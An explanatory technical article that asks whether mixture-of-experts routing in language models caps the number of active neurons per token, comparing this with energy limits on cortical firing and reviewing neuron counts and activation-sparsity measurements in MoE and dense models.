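# Does mixture-of-experts routing cap the number of active neurons per token?

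## How expert routing works and why it is compared with the brain's energy limit

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network that contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each piece of input. Several of the largest open language models are MoE models, including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. They are transformers, the standard architecture for language models, which process text as tokens (words or parts of words) and pass each token through a stack of layers as a vector (a long list of numbers). Because most experts don't run for any given token, most of the model's artificial neurons are inactive for that token.

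The human cerebral cortex also seems to keep most of its neurons quiet at any moment. Neuroscientists have traced this to the energy each nerve impulse uses, which is too high for the brain to support many at once. An MoE model might be easier to interpret than an ordinary one if routing limits activity in a similar way and if a small set of active neurons is easier to understand than a large one, but both assumptions need checking.

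### The feed-forward layer and its neurons

Each transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens. The feed-forward layer then works on each token separately: it expands the token's vector into a longer hidden vector and projects the result back to the original length. A neuron is one coordinate of that hidden vector. In most current models the layer uses a formula with the name SwiGLU:

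$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad \mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,h$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector, of length $d$, and $h$ is the hidden vector, of length $m$. The three $W$ matrices hold the learned weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The function $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ returns large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero.

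Neuron $i$ therefore computes an activation $h_i$ from the incoming vector and adds $h_i$ times its own column of $W_{\text{down}}$ to the output. When $h_i$ is close to zero, the neuron contributes almost nothing. But a SwiGLU neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, so anyone counting the neurons that fire has to pick a threshold.

A dense model computes all $m$ neurons of every feed-forward layer for every token. Each layer's three matrices hold $3dm$ weights, and the computation for each token uses all of them.

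### Experts and the router

An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward layer with $N$ experts. Each expert is itself a small feed-forward network with its own three matrices. A router, which is a small learned function, gives every expert a score $s_i$ for the current token, and only the $k$ experts with the highest scores run. This is top-k routing. In the form that Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, gives for current language models, the layer's output is

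$$y = x + \sum_{i\in\mathcal{K}} g_i\,E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in\mathcal{K}} e^{s_j}}$$

where $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of $k$ selected experts, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and the weights $g_i$ add up to one. The $x$ at the front is there because the layer adds to the token's vector and does not overwrite it.

Take a layer with four experts and $k=2$, and let the token be the word "bank". The scores below are invented.

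| Expert | Router score | Selected | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0 | yes | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.5 | no | none |
| 3 | 1.0 | yes | 0.27 |
| 4 | −1.0 | no | none |

The layer computes the weights by exponentiating the two remaining scores, which gives $e^{2.0}=7.39$ and $e^{1.0}=2.72$, and dividing each result by their sum, 10.11. Expert 1 gets a weight of $7.39/10.11=0.73$ and expert 3 gets 0.27. Suppose the token's vector is just $(1,1)$, expert 1 returns $(2,-1)$ and expert 3 returns $(0,3)$. The layer's output is then $(1,1)+0.73\,(2,-1)+0.27\,(0,3)=(2.46,\,1.08)$.

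The hardware never runs experts 2 and 4 for this token, so their neurons have no activation at all, rather than an activation of zero. If each expert has 1,000 neurons, the layer computes 2,000 of its 4,000 neurons. The next token might go to experts 2 and 4, and the next layer has its own router and experts, but each token still uses two experts per layer, however easy or hard it is. The active share is the ratio $k/N$, here one half.

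Some implementations turn the scores into weights before selecting the experts and others do so afterward, which changes the $g_i$ but not the number of experts that run. That number does vary from token to token in expert-choice routing, where each expert takes the tokens for which its score is highest. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this variant alongside the usual kind.

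Many models also have one or more shared experts, which process every token whatever the router decides. Their outputs simply join the sum:

$$y = x + \sum_{j} E^{\text{shared}}_j(x) + \sum_{i\in\mathcal{K}} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

The DeepSeekMoE model introduced shared experts, which are always active, in this setting. Its designers reasoned that routed experts would otherwise each have to learn the same common knowledge, which shared experts could hold once. Shared experts are optional. Li notes that the Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters selects 8 of 128 experts and has no shared one.

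### What routing is for

Routing lets a model add parameters without a proportional increase in computation per token. In a dense model, making the feed-forward layers ten times wider multiplies both their weights and their computation per token by ten. In an MoE with $k$ and expert size held constant, going from 16 experts to 160 also multiplies the expert weights by ten, but each token still passes through only $k$ experts. To estimate how many parameters are used for one token, Li adds the fraction $k/N$ of the routed experts' parameters to the parameters that are always used: those in attention, the other dense parts of the model and any shared experts.

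Designers have made expert routing very sparse in models such as Kimi K2, which has 384 routed experts per layer and selects 8 of them for each token, about 2%. The model uses 32.6 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters on each token, about 3%. This share is higher because attention and the shared expert run for every token.

The basic idea is from 1991, but originally every expert ran on every input, so computation grew in proportion to the number of experts. In 2017 Shazeer and colleagues applied top-k routing to very large networks, adding random noise to the router's scores before selecting the k highest. The Switch Transformer of 2021 used only one expert per token, which simplified execution and reduced communication between devices.

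Expert routing saves only computation, since the machines still have to hold all the experts in memory. A router also tends to send most tokens to a few experts, so training needs some form of load balancing to spread the tokens more evenly. Because the purpose of routing is to save computation, any gain in interpretability is a side effect.

### Why cortical neurons are mostly quiet

The adult human brain is about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, reports that a mental task often changes this consumption by less than 5%. Neurons therefore have to share a large but nearly constant supply of energy.

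A neuron signals by firing spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel down its axon and trigger the release of chemical transmitter at its synapses. Each spike lets ions leak across the cell membrane, and the cell has to pump them back using ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel.

Levy and Baxter (1996), in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, asked what this cost does to the best way of representing information. Earlier work had looked for codes with the largest capacity. They showed that such codes are in general not the best ones once energy counts, and that costlier activity favours a lower average firing rate. The simplest case takes a few lines. Let a neuron be either silent, at a cost of 1, or active, at a cost of $r$, and let it be active a fraction $p$ of the time. It can then carry at most $H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits per time step, at an average cost of $1+(r-1)p$. Maximizing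 bits per unit of energy leads to the condition

$$p=(1-p)^r$$

If a neuron uses no more energy when active than when silent ($r=1$), it should be active half the time. The best fraction falls to about 16% at $r=10$ and about 3% at $r=100$. The best fraction for a real brain therefore depends on its value of $r$, which nobody had worked out in detail in 1996.

In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, Attwell and Laughlin (2001) used membrane areas, ion channel measurements and synapse counts to estimate how much energy signaling takes in rodents. One spike used about 710 million ATP molecules, a little over half for the spike itself and the rest for the synapses it sets off. Keeping a neuron and its companion glial cell at rest used about 440 million per second. At an average of 4 spikes per second, spikes accounted for 47% of signaling energy, the receiving side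 of the synapses for 34%, and resting potentials for 13%.

Attwell and Laughlin then used these energy figures to compare codes. Suppose a group of neurons must represent 100 different conditions, one at a time. With one dedicated neuron per condition, the group needs 100 neurons and uses $100R+A$, where $R$ is the energy a neuron uses at rest and $A$ is the extra energy an active one uses. If two neurons fire for each condition, 15 neurons are enough, because they form 105 different pairs, and the total drops to $15R+2A$. At 4 spikes per second, $A$ is about $6.4R$, so energy use falls from about $106R$ to $28R$. Using three active neurons per condition raises it slightly. From calculations like this, they predicted codes in which at most about 15% of neurons are active at the same time.

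Both of these results say which code would be cheapest. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, asked how much activity the human cortex can afford. Human cortical neurons have longer axons and dendrites than those of rats and make more synapses, and scaling the rodent prices accordingly gave 2.4 billion ATP per spike, 3.3 times the figure for a rat. On the supply side, measurements of glucose consumption imply that the whole cortex uses about $3.4\times10^{21}$ ATP per minute. About half of that runs the ion pumps. Resting potentials take most of the pumps' half, which leaves $3.9\times10^{20}$ per minute for spikes. Of the 2.4 billion ATP per spike, 2.2 billion is pumping, and the cortex has about 19 billion neurons, so

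$$\frac{3.9\times10^{20}}{60\times 1.9\times10^{10}\times 2.2\times10^{9}}\approx 0.16 \text{ spikes per second per neuron}$$

A rate of 0.16 spikes per second is about one spike every six seconds. A neuron sending a signal fires much faster, and Lennie took 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, or 50 per second, as a strong signal. Dividing 50 by 0.16 gives the paper's best-known result, that the energy supply can support a strong signal in 1 of every 312 neurons, about 0.3%, if all the others are completely silent.

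The least certain input is the share of energy that goes to the pumps. Published values run from 40% to 60%, and over that range the sustainable firing rate varies from 0.02 to 0.30 spikes per second. Lennie also tried a case in which several uncertain quantities all take values that imply low energy use per spike. The rate then rises to 0.94, or about 1 strongly active neuron in 53. The best estimates therefore support the claim that fewer than 1% of neurons can be substantially active at once, but the most generous ones support only a limit of a few percent. The limit also depends on the definition of "active". If active neurons fired at 10 spikes per second instead of 50, the best estimate would allow five times as many of them.

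By Lennie's figures, a neuron sending a strong signal uses more than 100 times as much energy as a silent one. At that ratio, Levy and Baxter's analysis puts the most efficient share of active neurons at about 3%. But the brain's energy supply cannot sustain even 3% across the whole cortex. If one region runs at that level, most others have to be nearly quiet, and less than a tenth of the cortex can be working at once. Energy therefore has to go to whichever regions the task needs, which Lennie connected with attention and with the local changes in blood flow that brain scanners detect. In both the cortex and an MoE model, only a small part works at any time, and the input determines which part. This makes the comparison with routing closer, although a limit on ATP and a fixed $k$ may be different sorts of limit.

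Later measurements lowered the estimated energy use of spikes. The 2001 budget assumed that a spike lets in four times the theoretical minimum of sodium, a factor taken from the squid giant axon. Recordings from mammalian cortical neurons put the factor at only 1.24. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, recalculated the rodent budget with this value. Spikes fell from 47% of signaling energy to 21%, the receiving side of synapses rose from 34% to 50%, and the total dropped by 32%. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a review, also concludes that the early budgets overestimated the energy used by spikes, but notes that they may have underestimated the energy used to recycle synaptic vesicles.

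Howarth and colleagues did not recompute how many neurons can be active, but replacing 4 with 1.24 in Lennie's calculation lowers the energy per spike by roughly a quarter. The energy budget then allows about 0.22 spikes per second, or 1 strongly active neuron in about 230, which is still well under 1%. The 15% figure is more sensitive to this change. In the example with 100 conditions, the lower energy per spike reduces $A$ to about $4R$, and a group of ten neurons with three active then uses slightly less energy than a group of fifteen with two active. The argument that activity in the human cortex is very low is therefore more robust than any particular optimum.

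### Superposition, and why a limit on activity might matter

People interpreting a neural network would like each neuron to be monosemantic, meaning it responds to one concept. But many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. For example, if a neuron responds to both legal citations and cooking temperatures, an observer can't determine from a high activation alone which one it might indicate.

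One explanation is superposition. A model may need to represent more features (properties of the text that it makes use of) than its vectors have dimensions, and it can do so by letting the features' directions overlap. Suppose that feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and points along the unit vector $v_i$, so that the full vector is $\sum_i a_i v_i$. Reading off feature $j$ by projecting on $v_j$ gives

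$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

The sum on the right is interference. It vanishes when all the directions are perpendicular, but $d$ dimensions have room for only $d$ perpendicular directions. Three features in a plane, spaced 120 degrees apart, each have a projection of −½ on the others. If only the first is present, at strength 1, the other two read −½, and a function that discards negative values removes the error. If the first two are both present, each reads ½ instead of 1, and the error stays. Overlap is therefore cheap when features rarely occur together and expensive when they often do. (Superposition is not the only source of polysemantic neurons. A model with room to spare can still place its features at an angle to its neurons.)

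A limit on activity could either reduce or increase the overlap between features. If only a few neurons can take part in each computation, a feature cannot spread over many of them, so the model might do best to give it its own neuron. A router could also keep clashing features from interfering by sending the tokens that contain them to different experts. But each expert is narrow, so a token that needs many features at once has fewer neurons to carry them, which favors more overlap.

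The neuroscience does not settle it either. In Attwell and Laughlin's example the cheap code is the one with 15 neurons, and in that code every neuron takes part in about 13 of the 100 conditions. The code with one neuron per condition would be perfectly readable, and it costs almost four times as much. An energy limit can favour neurons that are quiet most of the time and still polysemantic. So it takes more than a low count of active neurons to show that a model is readable, and the question in the title comes apart into three:

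1. Does routing limit the number of neurons that the model *computes* for a token? This is a matter of architecture, and the answer follows from $k$, the size of the experts and whatever always runs.
2. Does routing limit the number of neurons that *fire*? Selecting an expert computes all of its neurons, but many of them may come out close to zero. Neurons in a dense model may do so too. Only measurement can tell, and the result depends on the threshold.
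3. Does routing make the model *more readable*? Pan and colleagues say that MoE models lend themselves more naturally to interpretability work, because an identifiable subset of the weights processes each input, and they mention experts that seem to specialize in punctuation or proper nouns. But knowing which weights ran is not the same as knowing what they computed, and an expert with a recognizable specialty can still consist of polysemantic neurons.

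## Counting the neurons that routing allows per token

Anyone with a model's configuration file can work out how many neurons it computes for a token, without running the model. Take a layer with $N$ routed experts, of which the router selects $k$, and $S$ shared experts. Let $m$ be the width of a routed expert, meaning its number of neurons, and $m_s$ the width of a shared one. The computed neurons $C$ and the layer's whole pool of neurons $P$ are then

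$$C = k\,m + S\,m_s, \qquad P = N\,m + S\,m_s$$

Some models also have a few dense layers, usually at the start, where $C$ and $P$ both equal the layer's full width. The sum of $C$ over all layers divided by the sum of $P$ is the fraction of feed-forward neurons that the model computes for one token. This fraction is the same for every token unless the design lets $k$ vary, and it is only an upper limit on the fraction that fire.

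OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, selects 8 of 64 experts in each layer for each token. Each expert is 1,024 neurons wide and there is no shared expert, so the model computes $8\times1{,}024=8{,}192$ of the layer's $64\times1{,}024=65{,}536$ neurons, or 12.5%.

In DeepSeek-V4's configuration files, $k$ is `num_experts_per_tok`, $N$ is `n_routed_experts`, $S$ is `n_shared_experts` and $m$ is `moe_intermediate_size`. Other developers use slightly different names. An expert's first step produces two numbers per neuron, one from $W_{\text{gate}}$ and one from $W_{\text{up}}$. Software often stores these two matrices as one, so reading the width off the combined matrix doubles the neuron count.

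### Seven configurations

| Model | Selected / routed experts | Shared experts | Expert width | Computed neurons per MoE layer | All neurons in the layer | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 / 8 | 0 | $m$ | $2m$ | $8m$ | 25% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 / 64 | 0 | 1,024 | 8,192 | 65,536 | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 / 128 | 0 | $m$ | $8m$ | $128m$ | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 / 256 | 1 | 2,048 | 18,432 | 526,336 | 3.5% |
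| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 / 256 | 1 | 2,048 | 14,336 | 526,336 | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 / 384 | 1 | 3,072 | 21,504 | 1,182,720 | 1.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 16 / 896 | 2 | 3,072 | 55,296 | 2,758,656 | 2.0% |

*MoE-Spec* (McDanel, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the expert counts for the first three models. DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the figures for both V4 models, and the third-party page *DeepSeek V4 Technical Details* gives those for V3. Mixtral and Qwen3 have no shared experts, so the expert width cancels and the fraction of neurons that routing allows per token is $k/N$.

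Hugging Face's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists a "latent MoE dimension" of 3,584 and an expert width of 3,072. The latent dimension is the length of the vector that goes into a routed expert, so only the expert width counts neurons. The card doesn't separately give the width of the two shared experts. *GC-MoE K3* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a faster implementation of this layer, puts it at 3,072 each. With that width, the share is 2.0%.

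Shared experts run for every token, so they make up a larger share of the neurons computed per token than of all the expert neurons in the model. V4-Pro routes each token to 6 of 384 experts, or 1.6%, and the shared expert raises the fraction of neurons computed to 1.8%. The shared expert therefore accounts for one in seven of the neurons that V4-Pro computes for each token.

Dense layers matter much less in a deep model. K3 has 92 MoE layers and one dense layer, which has 33,792 neurons according to the configuration data in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. In total, K3 computes 5.12 million of its 253.8 million feed-forward neurons per token, which is still 2.0%.

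The published parameter totals provide a check on the width in the table. A V4-Pro neuron has $3\times7{,}168=21{,}504$ weights, which is by coincidence also the number of computed neurons per layer. All 61 layers are MoE layers, so the model has 72.1 million feed-forward neurons, which hold 1.55 trillion weights. This is close to DeepSeek's total of 1.6 trillion for the whole model. If the width were wrong by a third, the two figures would differ by hundreds of billions.

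K3's model card lists 104 billion active parameters. Multiplying its 2.8 trillion total parameters by 16/896 gives only 50 billion, because much of the model isn't routed. For the same reason, the ratio of active to total parameters, which is 3.7% for K3 and 3.1% for V4-Pro, overstates the fraction of neurons computed.

### The silent pool grows

A model can compute a small share of its neurons and still compute many of them. K3's share is about a sixth of OLMoE's, but K3 computes almost seven times as many neurons per layer.

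A neuron has $3d$ weights and requires the same computation in an expert as in a dense layer. An MoE layer of V4-Pro computes 21,504 neurons per token, so a dense layer that does the same amount of work would have 21,504 neurons and compute all of them. Routing adds another 1.16 million neurons that are not computed for that token, which lowers the share of active neurons by increasing the total.

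Some models contain both dense and MoE layers, so the two can be compared directly. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 688 billion parameters, in which a dense layer is 18,432 neurons wide and each expert is 2,048 wide. In an MoE layer, each token uses eight routed experts and one shared expert, so the layer computes $9\times2{,}048 = 18{,}432$ neurons per token, the same number as a dense layer. A.X K2 has 256 routed experts per layer and its predecessor had 192, but both use 33 billion parameters per token.

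DeepSeek made a bigger change of the same sort between V3 and V4-Pro, which both have 61 layers and token vectors of length 7,168. The number of neurons computed per token in an MoE layer rose by 17%, from 18,432 to 21,504, while the number left inactive more than doubled, from about 508,000 to 1.16 million. The active share therefore fell by about half.

Developers enlarge the pool of experts because it seems to help. Li notes that Kimi K2's developers reported gains from sparser routing at a fixed active budget. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) claims about 2.5 times K2's scaling efficiency for K3, but that figure also includes the effects of new attention methods and new training and data recipes, so it doesn't show how much the extra experts contributed.

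A brain could not add silent neurons so easily. In Lennie's energy budget, even silent neurons use energy, so with a fixed supply, adding more of them would leave less energy for spikes.

K3's MoE layers compute 55,296 neurons per token and its dense layer only 33,792, which seems to break the rule that equal computation means equal numbers of neurons. The counts differ because K3 shortens each token's vector from 7,168 to 3,584 numbers before the routed experts receive it, so each routed neuron has half the usual number of weights. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an Nvidia model that also uses this design, called LatentMoE, and explains that shortening the vector by some factor lets the designers multiply both $N$ and $k$ by that factor while keeping the resources needed for inference roughly constant.

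Counting weights instead of neurons makes the two kinds of layer in K3 match:

| Part of the layer | Weights used per token |
| --- | --- |
| 16 routed experts | 528 million |
| 2 shared experts | 132 million |
| Shortening the vector and restoring its length | 51 million |
| Router | 6 million |
| **MoE layer, total** | **718 million** |
| **Dense layer, total** | **727 million** |

The rule therefore holds for computation, but it holds for neurons only when they all have the same number of weights. LatentMoE doubles the number of computed neurons without changing $k/N$, which is another reason to report that number as well as the share.

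### What the count leaves out

Routing does not change the attention step, as the layer equations in *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) show. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, and the neurons it computes hold about 28 billion of them, so the neuron count leaves out roughly 21 billion.

Some recent models restrict attention by limiting how many earlier positions a token can draw on, which doesn't change the number of neurons. Some of V4-Pro's attention layers select 1,024 entries, each a summary of several tokens. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes a similar change in K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, where 24 of the 93 layers now select up to 2,048 positions.

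Routing also does not restrict the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer. A selected expert may use few neurons, but its output is a full-length vector that can change every coordinate of the stream. V4-Pro widens the stream to four vectors per token, or 28,672 numbers in total. The many interpretability methods that read features from the residual stream therefore read a dense vector in a routed model too.

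The count also fixes only how many neurons run, not which ones. Mixtral can choose 2 of 8 experts in 28 ways. OLMoE can choose 8 of 64 in about 4.4 billion ways, in every layer. Wider choice is part of the point: *Nemotron 3 Super* gives the exponential growth in possible combinations as the reason why raising $N$ and $k$ together improves quality. For an interpreter it means that two tokens with the same number of active neurons may share almost none of them. (In V4's first three layers the choice is at least easy to predict, because a fixed formula picks the experts from the token's identity alone. The number selected is still six.)

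### Many tokens at once

The limit applies to each token separately. When OLMoE processes ten tokens together, each layer calculates $10\times8{,}192=81{,}920$ activations, more than its 65,536 neurons, because several tokens use some of the same neurons. Lennie's limit covers the whole cortex at one moment, whereas routing sets no comparable limit on the whole machine. A server can process many users' tokens together.

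Other tokens also matter for interpretation, because the information attention brings in from them depends on the neurons the model computed for them. To trace a prediction, a researcher may need every expert the model used for any token in the passage.

A simple estimate of that number assumes that each token picks its experts uniformly at random and independently of the other tokens. A given expert in OLMoE then has a $1-8/64=7/8$ chance of not being among one token's eight. The chance that all ten tokens miss it is $(7/8)^{10}=0.263$, so on average about 17 of the 64 experts stay unused and 47 run for at least one token. For $n$ tokens the expected number is

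$$U(n)=N\left[1-\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)^{n}\right]$$

Sparser routing slows this growth but doesn't stop it. In V4-Pro, ten tokens would use about 56 of the 384 routed experts in a layer, a hundred would use about 304, and a thousand would use nearly all of them. V4-Pro accepts inputs of up to a million tokens.

Real routing departs from both assumptions. The router selects some experts more often than others, which lowers the number in use. If, hypothetically, half of OLMoE's experts received 90% of the selections, ten independent tokens would use about 37 experts instead of 47. Tokens in the same passage may also go to the same experts, because they share a subject and a context. In the extreme case, all ten would use the same eight. At the other extreme, eight tokens with no experts in common would cover all 64.

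The available measurements come from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several possible continuations and the large model checks them all in one pass. The number of distinct experts matters here because the hardware has to load each one from memory. McDanel and colleagues found that OLMoE used an average of 39 experts per layer for a draft of 31 tokens. The uniform formula predicts 63 experts for a draft of that size, and 39 for a draft of only seven tokens. With drafts of well over a hundred tokens, OLMoE used about 54.

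Unlike ordinary text, though, these drafts branch, so many of their tokens are alternative guesses for the same position and follow the same words. This probably makes their routing more similar than that of consecutive words, so the figure of 39 is weak evidence about a paragraph of 31 tokens.

*The Limits of Speculation* (2026) reports that, in shorter passes, the median number of distinct experts per layer rose from 12.1 for two positions to 29.0 for ten. The third position added 3.4 experts and the tenth added only 1.5, as one would expect when later tokens are increasingly routed to experts already in use.

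McDanel and colleagues also found that, for drafts of 63 tokens, the top 32 of OLMoE's 64 experts received 93% of the router's total weight. They tried keeping only some of the experts, chosen either by a fixed popularity ranking or by the router's scores for the current draft. When they kept at least half, the fixed ranking did about as well as the router's scores on most tasks, so general popularity seems to explain a good part of the overlap. With fewer experts, the fixed ranking fell further behind, which suggests that the particular text also matters.

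They wanted to cap the number of experts used by a whole group of tokens, which routing does not do. With a maximum of 32, OLMoE used 29 experts instead of 39 for a draft of 31 tokens. In the main version of the method, each token still gets its full $k$ experts, but only from the shortlist. Across the three models they tested, this made generation 10–30% faster than the standard method at comparable quality. Tighter limits reduced quality, most steeply in OLMoE.

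## Measuring how many of the allowed neurons fire

Published counts of how many computed neurons fire depend heavily on how the researchers define firing. Many older transformers used the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so a neuron fires if its activation is above zero. SwiGLU has no such clear cutoff. For example, a gate value of −1 becomes −0.27, and the neuron then multiplies that by a second number, which may be large. Researchers can either choose a magnitude below which a neuron counts as silent, or test how many of the smallest activations they can set to zero before the model's answers get worse.

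### Where to draw the line

Suppose ten neurons have activations of size 5, 3, 1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, which add up to 10. All ten are nonzero, six are above a threshold of 0.15, and the largest three make up 90% of the total. So the number of firing neurons is ten, six or three, depending on how we define firing.

The count of three comes from the top-p rule, which Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, apply to current models. For a vector $v$ of $n$ activations, the rule chooses the mask

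$$m_p=\arg\min_{m\in\{0,1\}^n}\|m\|_0\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|m\odot v\|_1\ge p\,\|v\|_1$$

Here $\|m\|_0$ is the number of ones in the mask and $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute activations. The rule keeps the smallest set of neurons that accounts for at least a fraction $p$ of that sum, and the sparsity is the fraction of neurons it drops. In the example, $p=0.9$ gives a sparsity of 70% and $p=0.95$ gives 50%.

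To avoid choosing $p$ arbitrarily, Szatkowski and colleagues apply the rule in every layer at many values of $p$ and run benchmarks at each value. They define a model's *critical sparsity* as the highest sparsity at which it keeps at least 99% of its original performance. *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution* (Park, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser cutoff, requiring a model to keep only 95% of its average benchmark score.

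The measured sparsity also depends on whether the researcher ranks neurons by the gate's output or by the activation $h_i$, which is the gate's output multiplied by a second number. The gate's output is available early in the computation. For the dense model Gemma3-27B, Szatkowski and colleagues found a critical sparsity of 53% when they removed small gate outputs and 74% when they removed small values of $h_i$.

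Even $h_i$ leaves out the size of the neuron's column in $W_{\text{down}}$. Luo, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Sparsing Law*, therefore use the whole contribution $n_i$, which is the activation times the column. They drop the set $D$ of neurons with the smallest contributions and compute the relative error in the layer's output:

$$\frac{\left\|\sum_{i\in D} n_i\right\|_2}{\|\mathrm{FFN}(x)\|_2}$$

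One method allows the same error in every layer and raises it until the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, is 1% worse. In a ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters, 61% fewer neurons counted as firing under this method than under the rule that any neuron above zero fires. So even in a model where many neurons output exactly zero, many of the nonzero ones have little effect on its predictions.

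Very large outliers can distort a rule based on shares of the total. In some layers of Gemma3-27B, the rule drops neurons even at $p=1$. Szatkowski and colleagues suspect that a few gate values in these layers are so large that the smallest ones are lost to rounding.

Finally, the researcher has to choose what to divide by. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026), which examines neurons in a routed audio-language model, assigns an activation of zero to every neuron in an unselected expert. Every neuron's firing rate is then computed over the same tokens, but the rate mixes the router's choice with the neuron's own behavior. If an expert receives one token in 16 and a neuron in it fires on half of those, the neuron fires on only about 3% of all tokens. Intra-expert sparsity, the fraction of neurons inside the selected experts that do not fire, separates the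 two effects. Researchers who assign zeros can still compute it if they store how many tokens each expert received, as was done in that paper.

### Deleting neurons from routed models

Park and colleagues tested eight existing MoE models of 1 billion to 400 billion parameters without retraining them. For each token, they ranked the neurons in every selected expert and set the lowest-ranked ones to zero. They ran the models on five benchmarks: ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, Winogrande and TruthfulQA. The cutoffs ranged from 26.5% to 90.8%, and larger models generally tolerated more deletion.

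| Model | Total parameters | Selected / routed experts | Expert width | Routed neurons computed per layer | Sparsity at the 95% cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granite-1B-A400M | 1 billion | 8 / 32 | 512 | 4,096 | 26.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 8 / 256 | 512 | 4,096 | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 8 / 256 | 1,024 | 8,192 | 87.4% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 400 billion | 1 / 128 | 8,192 | 8,192 | 90.8% |

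The shared experts mattered more per neuron than the routed ones. In the larger Qwen3.5 models, when Park and colleagues left the shared expert intact, they could delete over 98% of the selected routed neurons before the score fell below the cutoff.

The results for the 35B model imply that its shared expert is as wide as one routed expert, since deleting 64% of its routed neurons removes 57% of all its computed neurons, a ratio of 9 to 8. If the same holds for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an MoE layer computes $9\times1{,}024=9{,}216$ neurons per token, and a sparsity of 87.4% leaves 1,161 of them. The shared expert accounts for 1,024, so only 137 of the 8,192 routed neurons remain, or about 17 in each selected expert.

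The whole layer has 263,168 neurons, so the 1,161 are about 1 in 227. The updated energy figures gave almost the same limit for strongly active neurons in the human cortex, about 1 in 230. The match is a coincidence, because the model's figure depends on how much accuracy the researchers were willing to lose.

In Park and colleagues' results for the 35B model, the full model's average score is 70.9%, so the 95% cutoff is 67.4% and a 99% cutoff would be 70.2%.

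| Neurons deleted, out of all computed | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 70.9% |
| 57% | 68.2% |
| 72% | 67.6% |
| 79% | 67.7% |
| 84% | 67.5% |
| 87% | 65.7% |

The model just passes the 95% test at 84%, but it fails a 99% test at 57%. The stricter test would therefore require at least 1,980 neurons per layer instead of about 710. Some of the early loss may come from the method. The published code for this faster version keeps a neuron only if its gate value is above a cutoff, so it also deletes neurons with large negative gate values. Luo and colleagues warn that ignoring negative outputs can harm SiLU models.

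Park and colleagues also examined one expert, the first in the first layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, while the model read text from Wikipedia. Of its activations, 54.85% were between −0.003 and 0.003. When they kept only the top 5% of activations, 284 of the expert's 512 neurons had none left for any token, while a few had more than 2,000. The average was 235.

Those 284 neurons are 55% of the expert, about the same as the share of activations that are near zero. If those activations come mostly from these neurons, then much of the expert is unused, and its effective width is closer to 230 than to 512. Unused neurons lower the average activity without making the others any more selective. But these figures come from one expert in one layer, and a neuron that is never in the top 5% may still have moderate activations.

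A test of three other MoE models gave similar results. In *Mixture of Neuron Experts*, Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2025) ranked neurons by the size of their gate outputs and found that removing up to 60% from the selected experts made little difference to performance. Performance dropped substantially only after they removed more than 90%, and they estimate that about 30% of the neurons can preserve most of it.

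### Dense models are quiet too

These counts would show an effect of routing only if dense models had a larger fraction of firing neurons, and many do not. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) studied T5-Base, a dense ReLU transformer with 3,072 neurons per feed-forward layer. At the start of training, about half of the activations were nonzero. By the end, the average was 2.7%, or about 83 neurons per layer, which happens to be the share that DeepSeek-V4-Flash's router allows. Nothing in T5-Base's architecture or training objective limited activity.

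Li and colleagues checked whether dead neurons explained the result. In T5's first layer, over about 400,000 tokens, every neuron fired at least occasionally, and 93.5% fired on less than a tenth of the tokens. Unlike the Qwen expert, T5 used different neurons for different inputs.

Sparse firing did not depend on meaningful labels either. When Li and colleagues trained an image model on completely random labels, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active. Because those labels contain no concepts, this result is another reason not to treat a low firing count as a sign of readability.

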